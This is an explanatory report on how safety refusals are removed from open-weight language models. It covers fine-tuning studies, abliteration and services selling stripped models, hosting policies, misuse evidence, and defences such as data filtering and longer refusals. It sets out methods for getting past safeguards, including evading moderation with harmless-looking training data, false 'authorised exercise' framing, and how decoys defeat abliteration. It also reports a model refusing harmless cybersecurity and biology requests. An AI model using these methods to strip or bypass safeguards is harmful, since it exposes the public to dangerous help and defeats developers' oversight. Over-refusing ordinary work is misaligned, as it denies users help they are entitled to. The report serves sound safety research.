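A hosted fine-tuning service seems the easiest route to an altered model, but the company can see the training examples, whereas nobody checks the examples of someone who trains on their own computer. In 2023, Qi and colleagues submitted 100 openly harmful examples, and OpenAI's checks on training data flagged none of them. GPT-4, which they tried as a judge, flagged all 100, so a better filter was possible. But it missed a second set of ten examples written to contain nothing harmful, and training on those also removed most of the refusals. The researchers told OpenAI about these results before publishing, and its checks may well have changed since.

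### What the early studies measured

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 showed how little fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's refusals. Their figures are often quoted together, though they measure different things.

| Study | Model | Examples | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 100 | One hour on a graphics card | Complied with 99.5% of harmful requests, up from 0% |
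| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Gave the most harmful grade of answer to 88.8% of requests, up from 1.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | About 5,000 | Under $200 | Refused 5 of 520 harmful requests |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | About 5,000 | Under $2.50 | Matched the best published jailbreaks |

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the widest range of models, eight chat models from five organisations. The researchers trained each model on 100 harmful questions and answers written by language models, after checking the examples by hand and correcting the grammar. The models complied with between 0 and 25.5 percent of 200 harmful requests before this training and at least 98 percent afterwards.

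The requests in this test came from three subject areas that the researchers had left out of the training, so the models had learned to stop refusing in general, not just memorised answers. After training on English alone, the altered Llama 2 also complied with 98.5 percent of the requests in Chinese and 92.5 percent of those in French. Across six tests of ordinary ability, the average scores of the eight models changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points.

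Developers had used around 100,000 examples to teach some of these models to be safe, and 100 examples undid that training. With 50, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 already complied with 93 percent of the requests. Qi and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Training on ten examples updated Llama 2's weights only five times, yet the model then gave the most harmful grade of answer to half of the test requests. They took this to suggest that safety training changes a model only near the surface.

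Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to apply the method to the largest open models. On a second set of 783 harmful requests, the original Llama 2 refused 95 percent and their altered model refused 0.6 percent. A person read every answer to catch refusals that an automatic search for stock phrases would miss. The altered model scored one point higher than the original on two tests of ability. They did not release the altered model, the examples or the exact method, to prevent others from misusing or repeating the work.

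Volkov, also at Palisade Research, then measured how much time better software saved. Standard methods removed the refusals from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 5 minutes and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes. Newer methods took 1 minute and 30 minutes. In the paper's rough history, the job took hundreds of hours on a graphics card in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

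The costs in the last two rows of the table cover different things, so the 80-fold difference between them doesn't measure how much cheaper removing safeguards became. The $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent included making the examples as well as renting the card. Volkov reused about 5,000 private examples left over from the earlier project, and the $2.50 covers only the time on the card.

Professionals also ran all four studies. They knew which method to use and how to tell whether it had worked, so the studies show how cheaply a practitioner can do the job but not how often a beginner would finish it. The studies also didn't measure whether the models' harmful answers were correct. Yang and colleagues had two people rate how harmful the answers were, and Volkov wrote that the answers looked reasonably good to the naked eye. A false answer about poisons could pass both checks.

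### Whether the examples are a real obstacle

In their survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of hostile training, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They write that it is unclear how much the need for training data limits attackers.

Data is the one input that none of the toolkits supply, so an unskilled user who wants to remove refusals is stuck if good examples are hard to get. Otherwise, the toolkits have removed nearly every obstacle.

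The training examples are probably fairly easy to get. Yang and colleagues needed only 100, which they had language models write. Once one person has made a set of examples, thousands of others can use it. The examples also don't need to cover the subject the user cares about, since refusals disappeared in areas the training didn't include.

Someone still has to know what a good training example looks like. Volkov describes datasets from two successive projects, the first with about 18,000 low-quality pairs and the second with about 5,000 better ones, so even the specialists improved their data with practice. A model trained on a few thousand careless, repetitive replies will learn the carelessness as well as the willingness to reply, and a beginner may not notice until long after the training.

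I think the need for training data is a weak obstacle for anyone who only wants a model to stop refusing, but a strong one for anyone who wants to make it better at something. Abliteration needs no example answers, which is probably the main reason it suits beginners better.

Abliteration can only remove something from a model, while fine-tuning can change anything, including the tone, length and factual content of its answers. In the security study by David and Gervais described earlier, training on 240 examples of defensive work raised the models' scores far more than erasing refusals did. Fine-tuning on good examples can therefore improve a model more than abliteration can, but poor examples can also do more damage.

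### Removing safeguards without meaning to

Everyone in these studies was trying to remove refusals, but a business that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' emails may weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

Qi and colleagues tested this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They also trained Llama 2 on a dataset of questions about images. They gave the models 330 requests that the developers' policies prohibit and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The figures below are the share of requests that received the worst grade.

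| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First text collection | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Second text collection | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | First text collection | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Second text collection | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | Questions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

The researchers offer two possible explanations. A model can forget earlier training while it learns something new. Or the examples, in which the model always does what the user asks, may lead it to favour helpfulness over caution. Whichever collection the researchers used, the model was most likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

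A novice can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, with no harmful data and no knowledge of refusal directions, though the effect is smaller than when someone does it deliberately. After ordinary training, Llama 2 gave answers in the most harmful category to 12 to 19 percent of test requests, compared with 80 percent after training on 100 harmful examples.

A person who removes refusals on purpose will test whether it worked, but a company that trains a model on its own paperwork may not notice that the model has lost them, because it will test how well the model handles the paperwork. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high school students whose makers trust the safety of the original model, and learn that something has changed only when a student gets an answer the original would have refused to give.

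Training details also affect how much safety a model loses, and unskilled users are likely to get them wrong. In the same study, settings that made larger and less stable changes to the weights generally reduced safety more. LoRA, the toolkits' usual method, may also increase the loss. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that models handling both images and text lost more safety when trained with LoRA than when trained in full on identical data. The study attributes this to a small number of harmful examples in the training set, which LoRA picked up more readily. After the researchers cleaned the data, the two methods performed about equally, but neither restored all of the lost safety.

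Adding examples of refusals to the training data reduces the damage to a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 of them into the first text collection, which lowered the share of worst-grade answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8 percent to about 20, still well above the original 5.5 percent. LoRA can be used to strengthen safeguards as well as remove them. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that using it to teach refusals to models that reason step by step avoided the loss of reasoning ability that safety training often causes.

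### What OpenAI could do that a toolkit user could not

Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests is easier than making it more capable in a dangerous field. The best evidence on the harder task comes from a test that OpenAI ran in 2025 before publishing its open-weight models. As noted earlier, the larger model stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. The company's methods show what the highest level of expertise adds.

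In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, training software as good as OpenAI's, the ability to collect expert data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker lacked only the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the refusals, rewarding answers that complied with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on a test of graduate-level science. This took only mild adjustment of the settings. Lermen and colleagues had done something similar for under $200, so this step did not require a company the size of OpenAI.

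For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it worked, and gave it a mixture of public and private data. For one dataset, they had another model insert mistakes into published laboratory procedures, and trained the open model to find them. The researchers say a novice probably could not have put together some of these datasets.

The released model had scored zero on written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it did better than OpenAI's comparison group of experts, who had scored about 20 percent. It still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a model that OpenAI sold at the time, on one of the company's tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, the two models scored about the same on average.

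The extra effort barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on the hardest competition problems rose by less than the margin of error. It also failed every exercise on a simulated network unless it received hints. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge and came from managing time poorly, misusing tools and abandoning good ideas too soon. Three further techniques each added at most four percentage points.

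Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing the refusals and to training with web search. A toolkit user could have removed the refusals. Training with web search requires a system that runs a model with live tools and scores what it does, which a simple web form can't provide. LLaMA-Factory offers some reward-based training, but the user still has to supply a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which in virology requires a virologist.

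OpenAI's expertise added surprisingly little on this model beyond what a cheaper method would already have exposed, but there are reasons to be cautious about that result. OpenAI was testing its own product shortly before launch and had an interest in a reassuring answer, although it had outsiders review the work and published the results that looked worse. The researchers also describe their datasets as small and their tools as basic, and acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might get more. Finally, the model had already been trained extensively, which left less for them to add. A less polished model may leave more room for improvement.

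The finding also concerns a model from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability. Removing the refusals alone would then be enough to cause concern, even without the virologist. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release, so it's hard to know how others would have done.

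### Mostly ordinary tools

People overwhelmingly use these toolkits for purposes unrelated to refusals. Summarising and labelling documents are typical uses. *Span-level Emotion-Cause-Category Triplet Extraction with Instruction Tuning LLMs and Data Augmentation* (2025) used LoRA to train models to find emotions in a text and what caused them. *DAgent* (2025) used it for a system that writes reports from databases. Both papers explain that they used LoRA because full fine-tuning is too expensive for many applications. Without LoRA, a university department or small company would often have no model of its own.

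None of the three toolkits has a function for removing safeguards. They carry out the same steps whether the training examples are medical notes or harmful answers, and only the file that the user provides differs. By contrast, a person who runs Heretic on its original settings wants to remove the model's refusals, although the program has since gained other uses. It would be a mistake to treat the two kinds of program alike just because people have used both to remove safeguards.

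Still, the toolkits have made removal easier. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Volkov used Unsloth's code to remove safeguards faster. No figures exist for the share of all fine-tuning that these models represent, and collecting them would be hard because most fine-tuning happens on private machines. The share must be small, given how many companies and researchers fine-tune models for their daily work, but it can still amount to many models.

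Restricting the toolkits would seriously burden their ordinary users and would hardly slow anyone who can program. LoRA is a short formula in a published paper, and practitioners were using it to remove refusals before LLaMA-Factory's paper appeared. Restrictions would stop people who depend on the toolkits, but they can now use a program built to remove refusals, which needs no examples.

A more useful change would help people who weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues suggested that the makers of open-source training software could mix examples of refusals into the data by default. A toolkit could also measure how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after training, and show the user both rates. Anyone who wanted to remove the refusals could easily turn these features off. But a school or clinic that had never thought about refusals would learn that its new model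 had lost some, and could decide what to do before anyone used it.

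## Ready-made models, paid services and coding agents

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that somebody else has already edited, so they don't need a toolkit or Heretic. They open the file in the same program that runs any other open-weight model.

### One edit, many copies

Copying an edited model costs almost nothing, so someone has to remove the safeguards only once. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a new open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They abliterated GLM-5.3 themselves, which took about 2,200 hours of graphics-card time and cost about $4,400, according to the Japanese trade-press article *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (ITmedia). The edited model refused about 3, 2 and 12 percent of the requests in three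 collections of harmful questions. It matched the original on a science test and lost only a few percent on some of the tests of hacking ability.

Few individuals would spend $4,400 to get past a chatbot's refusals. But if someone published an edit like this, the cost would be $4.40 per download after 1,000 downloads and about 4 cents after 100,000. Only one person would have to know how to edit the model, since everyone else could use a link to download it.

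The number of people who can remove a model's safeguards understates how many can use a model without them. The 10a Labs survey estimated that a little over 1,000 accounts were producing original uncensored models by March 2026. If that number fell to 100, users might have fewer models to choose from but would otherwise hardly notice.

Downloading an edited model can give a better result than running the program yourself. When Young compared his own edits with versions that other people had published, half of the published ones refused fewer requests than his best. A publisher can run Heretic twenty times and release only the best version, which a single run may not match.

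In May 2026, WXXI News carried a report by the US public radio network NPR that put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures count repositories, which are folders of files under one name. One person can create five repositories by uploading the same edit in five compressed sizes, and some repositories may hold models that nobody has ever opened. The tenfold rise therefore shows that more models are available, but not how many people use them.

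Abliterated models on the site also outnumber models whose refusals were removed by other means, according to research that WXXI News attributes to the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. This fits the fact that abliteration, unlike the other route, requires no example answers.

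The end user still has to choose among thousands of models, relying mostly on their makers' claims. One maker advertises that a model refused 7.5 percent of harmful requests in the maker's own tests. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), the counter-terrorism group Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity, one question at a time with no second attempt. Two of the models had had their safeguards deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57 percent of the answers were full refusals.

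### A stripped model as a service

The most capable open-weight models are far too big to run on a home computer, so downloading them is not enough. Tech Against Terrorism called this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it disappears as soon as somebody with enough machines runs the model for other people. The group imagined a model with its safeguards removed running as an online service in a permissive country, open to anyone with an account.

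By September 2026, Abliteration.ai, a company in Palo Alto, California, was selling access to its latest model, a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals edited out, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company was founded in 2025 and is named after the abliteration technique. Customers can type questions into a web page or connect their own software to the model, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

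The company uses the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024 and promises on its website that the model's abilities "carry over unchanged". Anthropic found some loss of ability when it edited the same model, but its results suggest that any loss would be small.

The service supplies the knowledge, code, data and computing power, so the customer only has to pay for it and judge whether the answers are any good. Using it takes about as much skill as using any chatbot.

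Abliteration.ai presents the service as a tool for defence. Security firms do red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points before criminals do. A tester checking whether a hospital's staff would fall for a fraudulent email has to write one, and a model that refuses to write it can't help. The company's co-founder, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers.

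There is demand for this. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests because they touched on cybersecurity or biology. Gizmodo thinks Abliteration.ai is aiming at these customers, but calls removing safeguards altogether a reckless response to excessive refusals.

The service has a few limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm and can't make images or video. Customers can add their own restrictions through a moderation layer, and SC Media reports that the company is working on preventing violence.

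The company does much less to find out who its customers are. SC Media reports that it has not introduced robust identity verification. According to Fame Systems, a German site that covers IT security, the company requires no standard identity check and keeps operational records from regular use, but not the questions or answers. The company argues that identity checks are poor at telling legitimate users from abusive ones, and that access barriers could shut out smaller providers.

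The argument about identity checks is partly right. A passport identifies somebody without showing what they intend to do with a piece of code. But people who have handed over a passport know that the police could later ask for it, and some will behave differently. Not storing questions protects a security tester who is describing a client's unrepaired weakness, but it also means that investigators may find nothing after a crime.

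Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to do harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor who hosts a podcast about AI, expects a grey market of companies selling altered copies of other developers' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was alarmed that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". Gizmodo likewise reported that no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards, and that the government's voluntary scheme for checking new models before release exempted open-source ones.

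A service is easier to control than a file, though, because it runs on an operator's machines, has founders and an address, and takes payments. The operator can block whole subjects, as Abliteration.ai does with two, and a government could require it to block more or keep records. Nobody can impose such controls on a model on a private laptop. The service is still more worrying than a download because it offers a very capable model to people who could never have run one themselves.

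### Asking an agent to do the work

A coding agent is a language model that can use a computer. It writes a command, runs it, reads the result and tries again until it finishes the job or stops. WXXI News notes that Heretic needs only two lines of instructions. An agent could handle the installation beforehand, and it might also repair a removal program that no longer works on new models.

No published study seems to have measured how often beginners using a coding agent manage to remove a model's refusals, or how often commercial agents decline to help, so confident claims about either are guesses.

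The closest measurements are of other kinds of work. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an attack on a web browser from publicly known flaws. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's, and would have cost $20.40 at the model's online prices, according to ITmedia. Editing a model with a packaged program is much more routine than attacking a browser, but the person in the test presumably knew what to ask for and could recognise success. A beginner would get less done in the same 20 minutes.

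Whether an agent refuses probably depends on how much of the purpose it can see. The purpose is clear in a request to strip a model's safeguards, but a request to fine-tune a model on a file of examples looks like one an ordinary business would make. Even an agent that read the file first could fail to recognize the purpose, as GPT-4 did with the ten harmless-looking examples that Qi and colleagues wrote.

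The reason a person gives for a request may also affect whether an agent helps. When Tech Against Terrorism kept the technical content of a request the same but changed the stated purpose from openly harmful to research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. Those requests were for help with terrorism, not with editing models, so the figures may not carry over. If agents respond similarly to requests to edit models, people who say they are studying AI safety will get more help than people who give no reason. Many of them will be telling the truth, since Arditi and colleagues edited models for that purpose, and an agent that refused all such requests would hinder safety research.

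A useful experiment would give several agents the same safeguard-removal task with different stated reasons. It would need to count completed tasks as well as refusals, because an agent that agrees to help but breaks the model hasn't lowered the skill required. It would also need a group of beginners working without an agent, to measure what the agent added.

Refusals by commercial agents could slow people down only to a limited extent, because agents can also run on open-weight models. A model whose refusals have already been removed is unlikely to refuse to help remove another model's.

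Agents would still make little difference to most end users, who can download a finished model faster than they could explain the job to an agent. They would matter more to people who want to edit a model that nobody has edited yet, or to train one on private data. Practitioners have done this work until now, and agents could let tool users do some of it.

### What the hosts allow

Most of the ready-made models are on Hugging Face, and most of the programs that make them are on GitHub. After NCITE showed abliterated models to members of Congress in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said in a video that such software was available "on kind of the black market". WYSU (2026), another station that carried the NPR report, added the correction that neither site is a black market. Both are large, legal businesses with published rules.

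GitHub told the Financial Times, in the article that The Irish Times also carried, that it bans content directly supporting ongoing unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It allows code that could be used to develop malware because such code has "educational value and provides a net benefit to the security community". Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, which covers uses such as terrorist content and sexual images made without consent, GitHub considers a project's context, including how its makers configure, market and document it. GitHub could therefore treat two programs with the same code differently if one advertised a forbidden use and the other promised only to remove refusals.

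Hugging Face's content policy covers models as well as code. It bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Transformer, 2026). *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside analysis by ConductAtlas, says that uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that people will use their content to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. It can also act case by case against models outside the listed categories, though ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets out no criteria or process.

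The word "designed" is hard to apply. Removing a model's refusals makes it answer questions about malicious code along with everything else, but that does not show that its maker designed it for malicious code. The host can't tell from the file itself, so it has little to go on except what the maker wrote about the model.

Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face did not apply even that test consistently. In early October 2026 it removed an edited GLM-5.3 whose maker had marketed it for offensive hacking. In November the same account still offered other models labelled abliterated or unrestricted, including another edit of GLM-5.3 available to users who accepted some conditions. Models from other accounts whose descriptions mentioned offensive security also remained up, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker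 asked why it had removed one model and left the rest.

Stricter enforcement of the same rule would mostly lead makers to tone down their descriptions. A ban on all models with their refusals removed would be clearer, but it would also cover models that people use for fiction, for research or to avoid being lectured. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that openness means less control over risk.

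Models can also move to another site when a host bans them. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing models that generate images, banned a class of models of real people after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on a chat platform, saved the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Weidmann expected something similar for text models, and told NPR he was working to keep Heretic available if the large sites began taking abliterated models down.

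The Civitai case also shows that pressure can work on a host that takes payments. Civitai banned the models, and although they remained available elsewhere, anyone looking for them had to find out where.

### How much misuse anyone has shown

There is little evidence that people have done harm with models stripped of their safeguards. The cases that WXXI News reports, of pornography, research into explosives and a tip about scam calls, all rest on what people wrote online, and none is a documented attack or fraud involving such a model. The claim about explosives, which named Trump Tower as the target, came from the Counter Extremism Project, a counter-terrorism non-profit. NPR itself called the evidence anecdotal.

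Tech Against Terrorism's larger tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. But the tracker doesn't show how many of the tools were models with their safeguards removed. Ordinary chatbots with their safeguards intact can account for such cases, and WXXI News reports that people have used popular ones to plan mass violence.

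The lack of evidence of crimes involving stripped models only weakly suggests that such crimes are rare. A company that runs a chatbot may have records of what a suspect asked it, and investigators can request them. A model on a suspect's own laptop sends nothing to anyone, so investigators can easily miss its part in a crime. Court cases also come months or years after the events. Counts of known cases will therefore overrepresent commercial chatbots.

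Tests of the models' capabilities are stronger evidence, though they don't measure actual use. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12 percent, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders.

The same tests suggest that removing GLM-5.3's refusals added less than one would expect. The unedited model complied with harmful tasks 64 percent of the time when the instructions falsely presented them as an authorised security exercise, and 92 percent when the testers wrote the beginning of its reasoning. The edited version reached 100 percent. ITmedia points out that the three figures come from different conditions, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a plausible lie was enough to get most of the compliance that the $4,400 edit provided. These techniques did not work on safeguarded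 Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude in competition with open-weight models, which is a reason for others to repeat the tests.

### The case for and against

Weidmann regarded a language model as a system for finding and processing information, much like a search engine. He believed criminals would use such models because criminals use tools, and he told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine".

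A model stripped of its safeguards adds little danger if it only repeats what a search would find. Tech Against Terrorism tried to test this by running web searches for the same requests, collecting what a competent person could find in a similar time, and grading the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material, and nine gave answers that the group judged accurate and usable. This was a pilot run by an organisation that campaigns on the issue, and most of the 27 models still had their safeguards. The result still weakens the comparison with a search engine, because a search engine leaves the reader to combine the information.

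Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at NCITE, worries more about the models' tone than the information they provide. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to bomb-making plans with cheerful approval, which could encourage someone who has no one else to talk to. The cheerfulness probably comes from the original training, and an edit aimed only at refusals leaves it in place. Hunter's concern applies even to a model that gets the chemistry wrong, since it can still approve of a lonely person's plan. Nobody has measured how often this happens or whether it changes what anyone does.

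Hunter also sees a use for these models, since police could simulate an attack with them. Noam Schwartz of Alice similarly accepts that they help security researchers and people trying to catch criminals. But he told the Financial Times that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that society needs to prepare, which his company sells help with.

Security professionals disagree about how useful the models are. Some firms value them for advanced red-teaming, according to SC Media, while others would rather fine-tune an existing model. The study by David and Gervais gives some support to fine-tuning, though a small firm may lack the training examples and skill to do it. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise Zhipu AI's safeguards, also say that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

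George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everybody. Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

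Weidmann's strongest argument was that if only governments and large companies have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will become permanent. Publishing weights partly addresses this concern, since anyone with the skill can alter them. Despite its warnings, Tech Against Terrorism also supports open weights because they let countries and institutions run capable systems under their own laws.

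The remaining disagreement is over people who can't remove safeguards themselves. Taking ready-made models off the large sites would barely affect practitioners, who can make another in an afternoon. It would affect end users, and a host can't tell from their downloads which are the casual wrongdoers Woodward worries about and which are the ordinary people Weidmann wanted to protect from a small group of companies.

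## Limits and defences that still demand skill

Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge, so no removal program, however easy to run, can make a model useful on a subject it never learned. Developers can therefore leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. They can also try to make the refusals harder to remove. The largest models are also difficult to modify because of their size, at least for people working at home.

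### Leaving knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model with little knowledge of the biology behind weapons but the usual knowledge of everything else. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on an ordinary collection of text and the others on versions with that biology filtered out.

A program first checked every document against a list of terms such as "pathogen". About 92 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training collection. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest as either worrying or ordinary biology. Both stages together took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the list,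 which was 8.4 percent of the main collection.

The researchers measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower the models' scores on general knowledge and common sense.

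The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times longer than models whose safeguards were added after pre-training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material.

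The filtered models could still use dangerous material in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the matching summary. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

They point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a trained biologist but less so for a novice, who may find a paper and not understand it, because language models are good at explaining difficult text.

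It's also unclear how far the result extends. The models were small, were never trained as chatbots, and were less capable than other open models of their size. In a review of the evidence, Casper and colleagues report that filtering did not work in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suggest that filtering can remove a whole scientific field but works poorly on narrow topics and on general tendencies, such as rudeness or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude without knowing any particular fact.

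Computer security is probably the hardest case, because a filter that removed everything about attacking software would also remove much of what a defender needs to know. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

### What it takes to put the knowledge back

Neither abliteration nor fine-tuning on a hundred examples of compliance teaches a model any biology. After either treatment, a model trained on filtered data would answer questions about viruses instead of refusing them, but its answers would be guesses.

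Someone who wanted to restore the knowledge would have to train the model on the missing material. This takes little computing, as each attempt by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. The toolkits described earlier supply most of the code.

The data is much harder to get. The collection used in these attempts holds 24,453 documents, and its makers reported spending over $200,000 to produce it and its companion collections and tests. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data for such an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert input. The collection was also a fairly harmless stand-in, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how much effort an attacker would need to put into the data before the training worked.

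Even a machine learning researcher would need a biologist for this job, to choose the documents and then to mark the model's answers. No packaged tool provides that expertise, so filtering seems the most promising of these defences against people with little skill.

As with every other safeguard on open weights, one capable group could undo this defence and publish the result. But while plenty of hobbyists enjoy removing refusals, very few people have both the expertise to teach a model dangerous biology and the wish to release it.

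O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology. They had another model rewrite the documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at spotting which answer sounded right.

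### Spreading a refusal over a longer answer

Other researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Most models refuse briefly and in nearly the same words each time. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this concentrates the refusal signal in one place inside the model, where it is easy to find. They tried to spread the signal out by training models to give longer refusals.

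The researchers had GPT-4o write an answer to each of 4,289 harmful requests. Each answer described the topic in neutral terms, declined to help, and gave a short ethical reason. For a question about faking email addresses, it explained what email spoofing is before refusing. The researchers mixed these with 5,711 ordinary examples, so that the models would stay helpful, and fine-tuned three small models on the result. They then abliterated both the original and the retrained models and compared how many of 550 harmful questions each refused.

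| Model | Ordinary refusals, before and after the edit | Longer refusals, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The original models' refusal rates fell by about 80 points, while the retrained models' rates fell by no more than 9.1 points. Learning the longer refusals lowered the retrained models' scores on a test of general knowledge by about one point.

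Editing also damaged the retrained models more than the ordinary ones. The share of the retrained Llama 2's replies that made sense fell from 100 to 89 percent, and its general knowledge score dropped by almost five points, compared with less than one point for the ordinary version. Abu Shairah and colleagues think that refusal had become entangled with the model's other abilities. This helps defenders, because anyone who removes the refusals gets a worse model.

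Longer refusals might also make the removal programs miscount. Heretic checks only the start of a reply for refusal phrases, so if a refusal opens with a paragraph about email, its "I'm sorry" might come too late to be counted. Heretic would then count the reply as compliance, and its search would rely on a wrong count. Nobody seems to have tested this.

These results come from the researchers' own tests, which covered models of at most 7 billion parameters and one form of the edit. Some users would also dislike the longer refusals, since they may well prefer a plain no to a lesson followed by a refusal.

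### Misleading the search for a direction

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tried to disrupt the comparison of averages that abliteration uses to find the refusal direction. They rewired a few little-used neurons so that a harmful request sets off a strong signal unrelated to refusal. The comparison then picks up this signal, so the edit removes mostly the decoy.

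Suppose the true refusal signal has a strength of 5, and the decoy adds a signal of strength 20 at right angles to it. The combined difference has a length of √(5² + 20²), or about 20.6. Its overlap with the refusal direction falls from 1 to 5 / 20.6, or about 0.24. By the rule from the earlier example, subtracting this new direction removes 0.24², or about 6 percent, of a signal that lies purely along the refusal direction.

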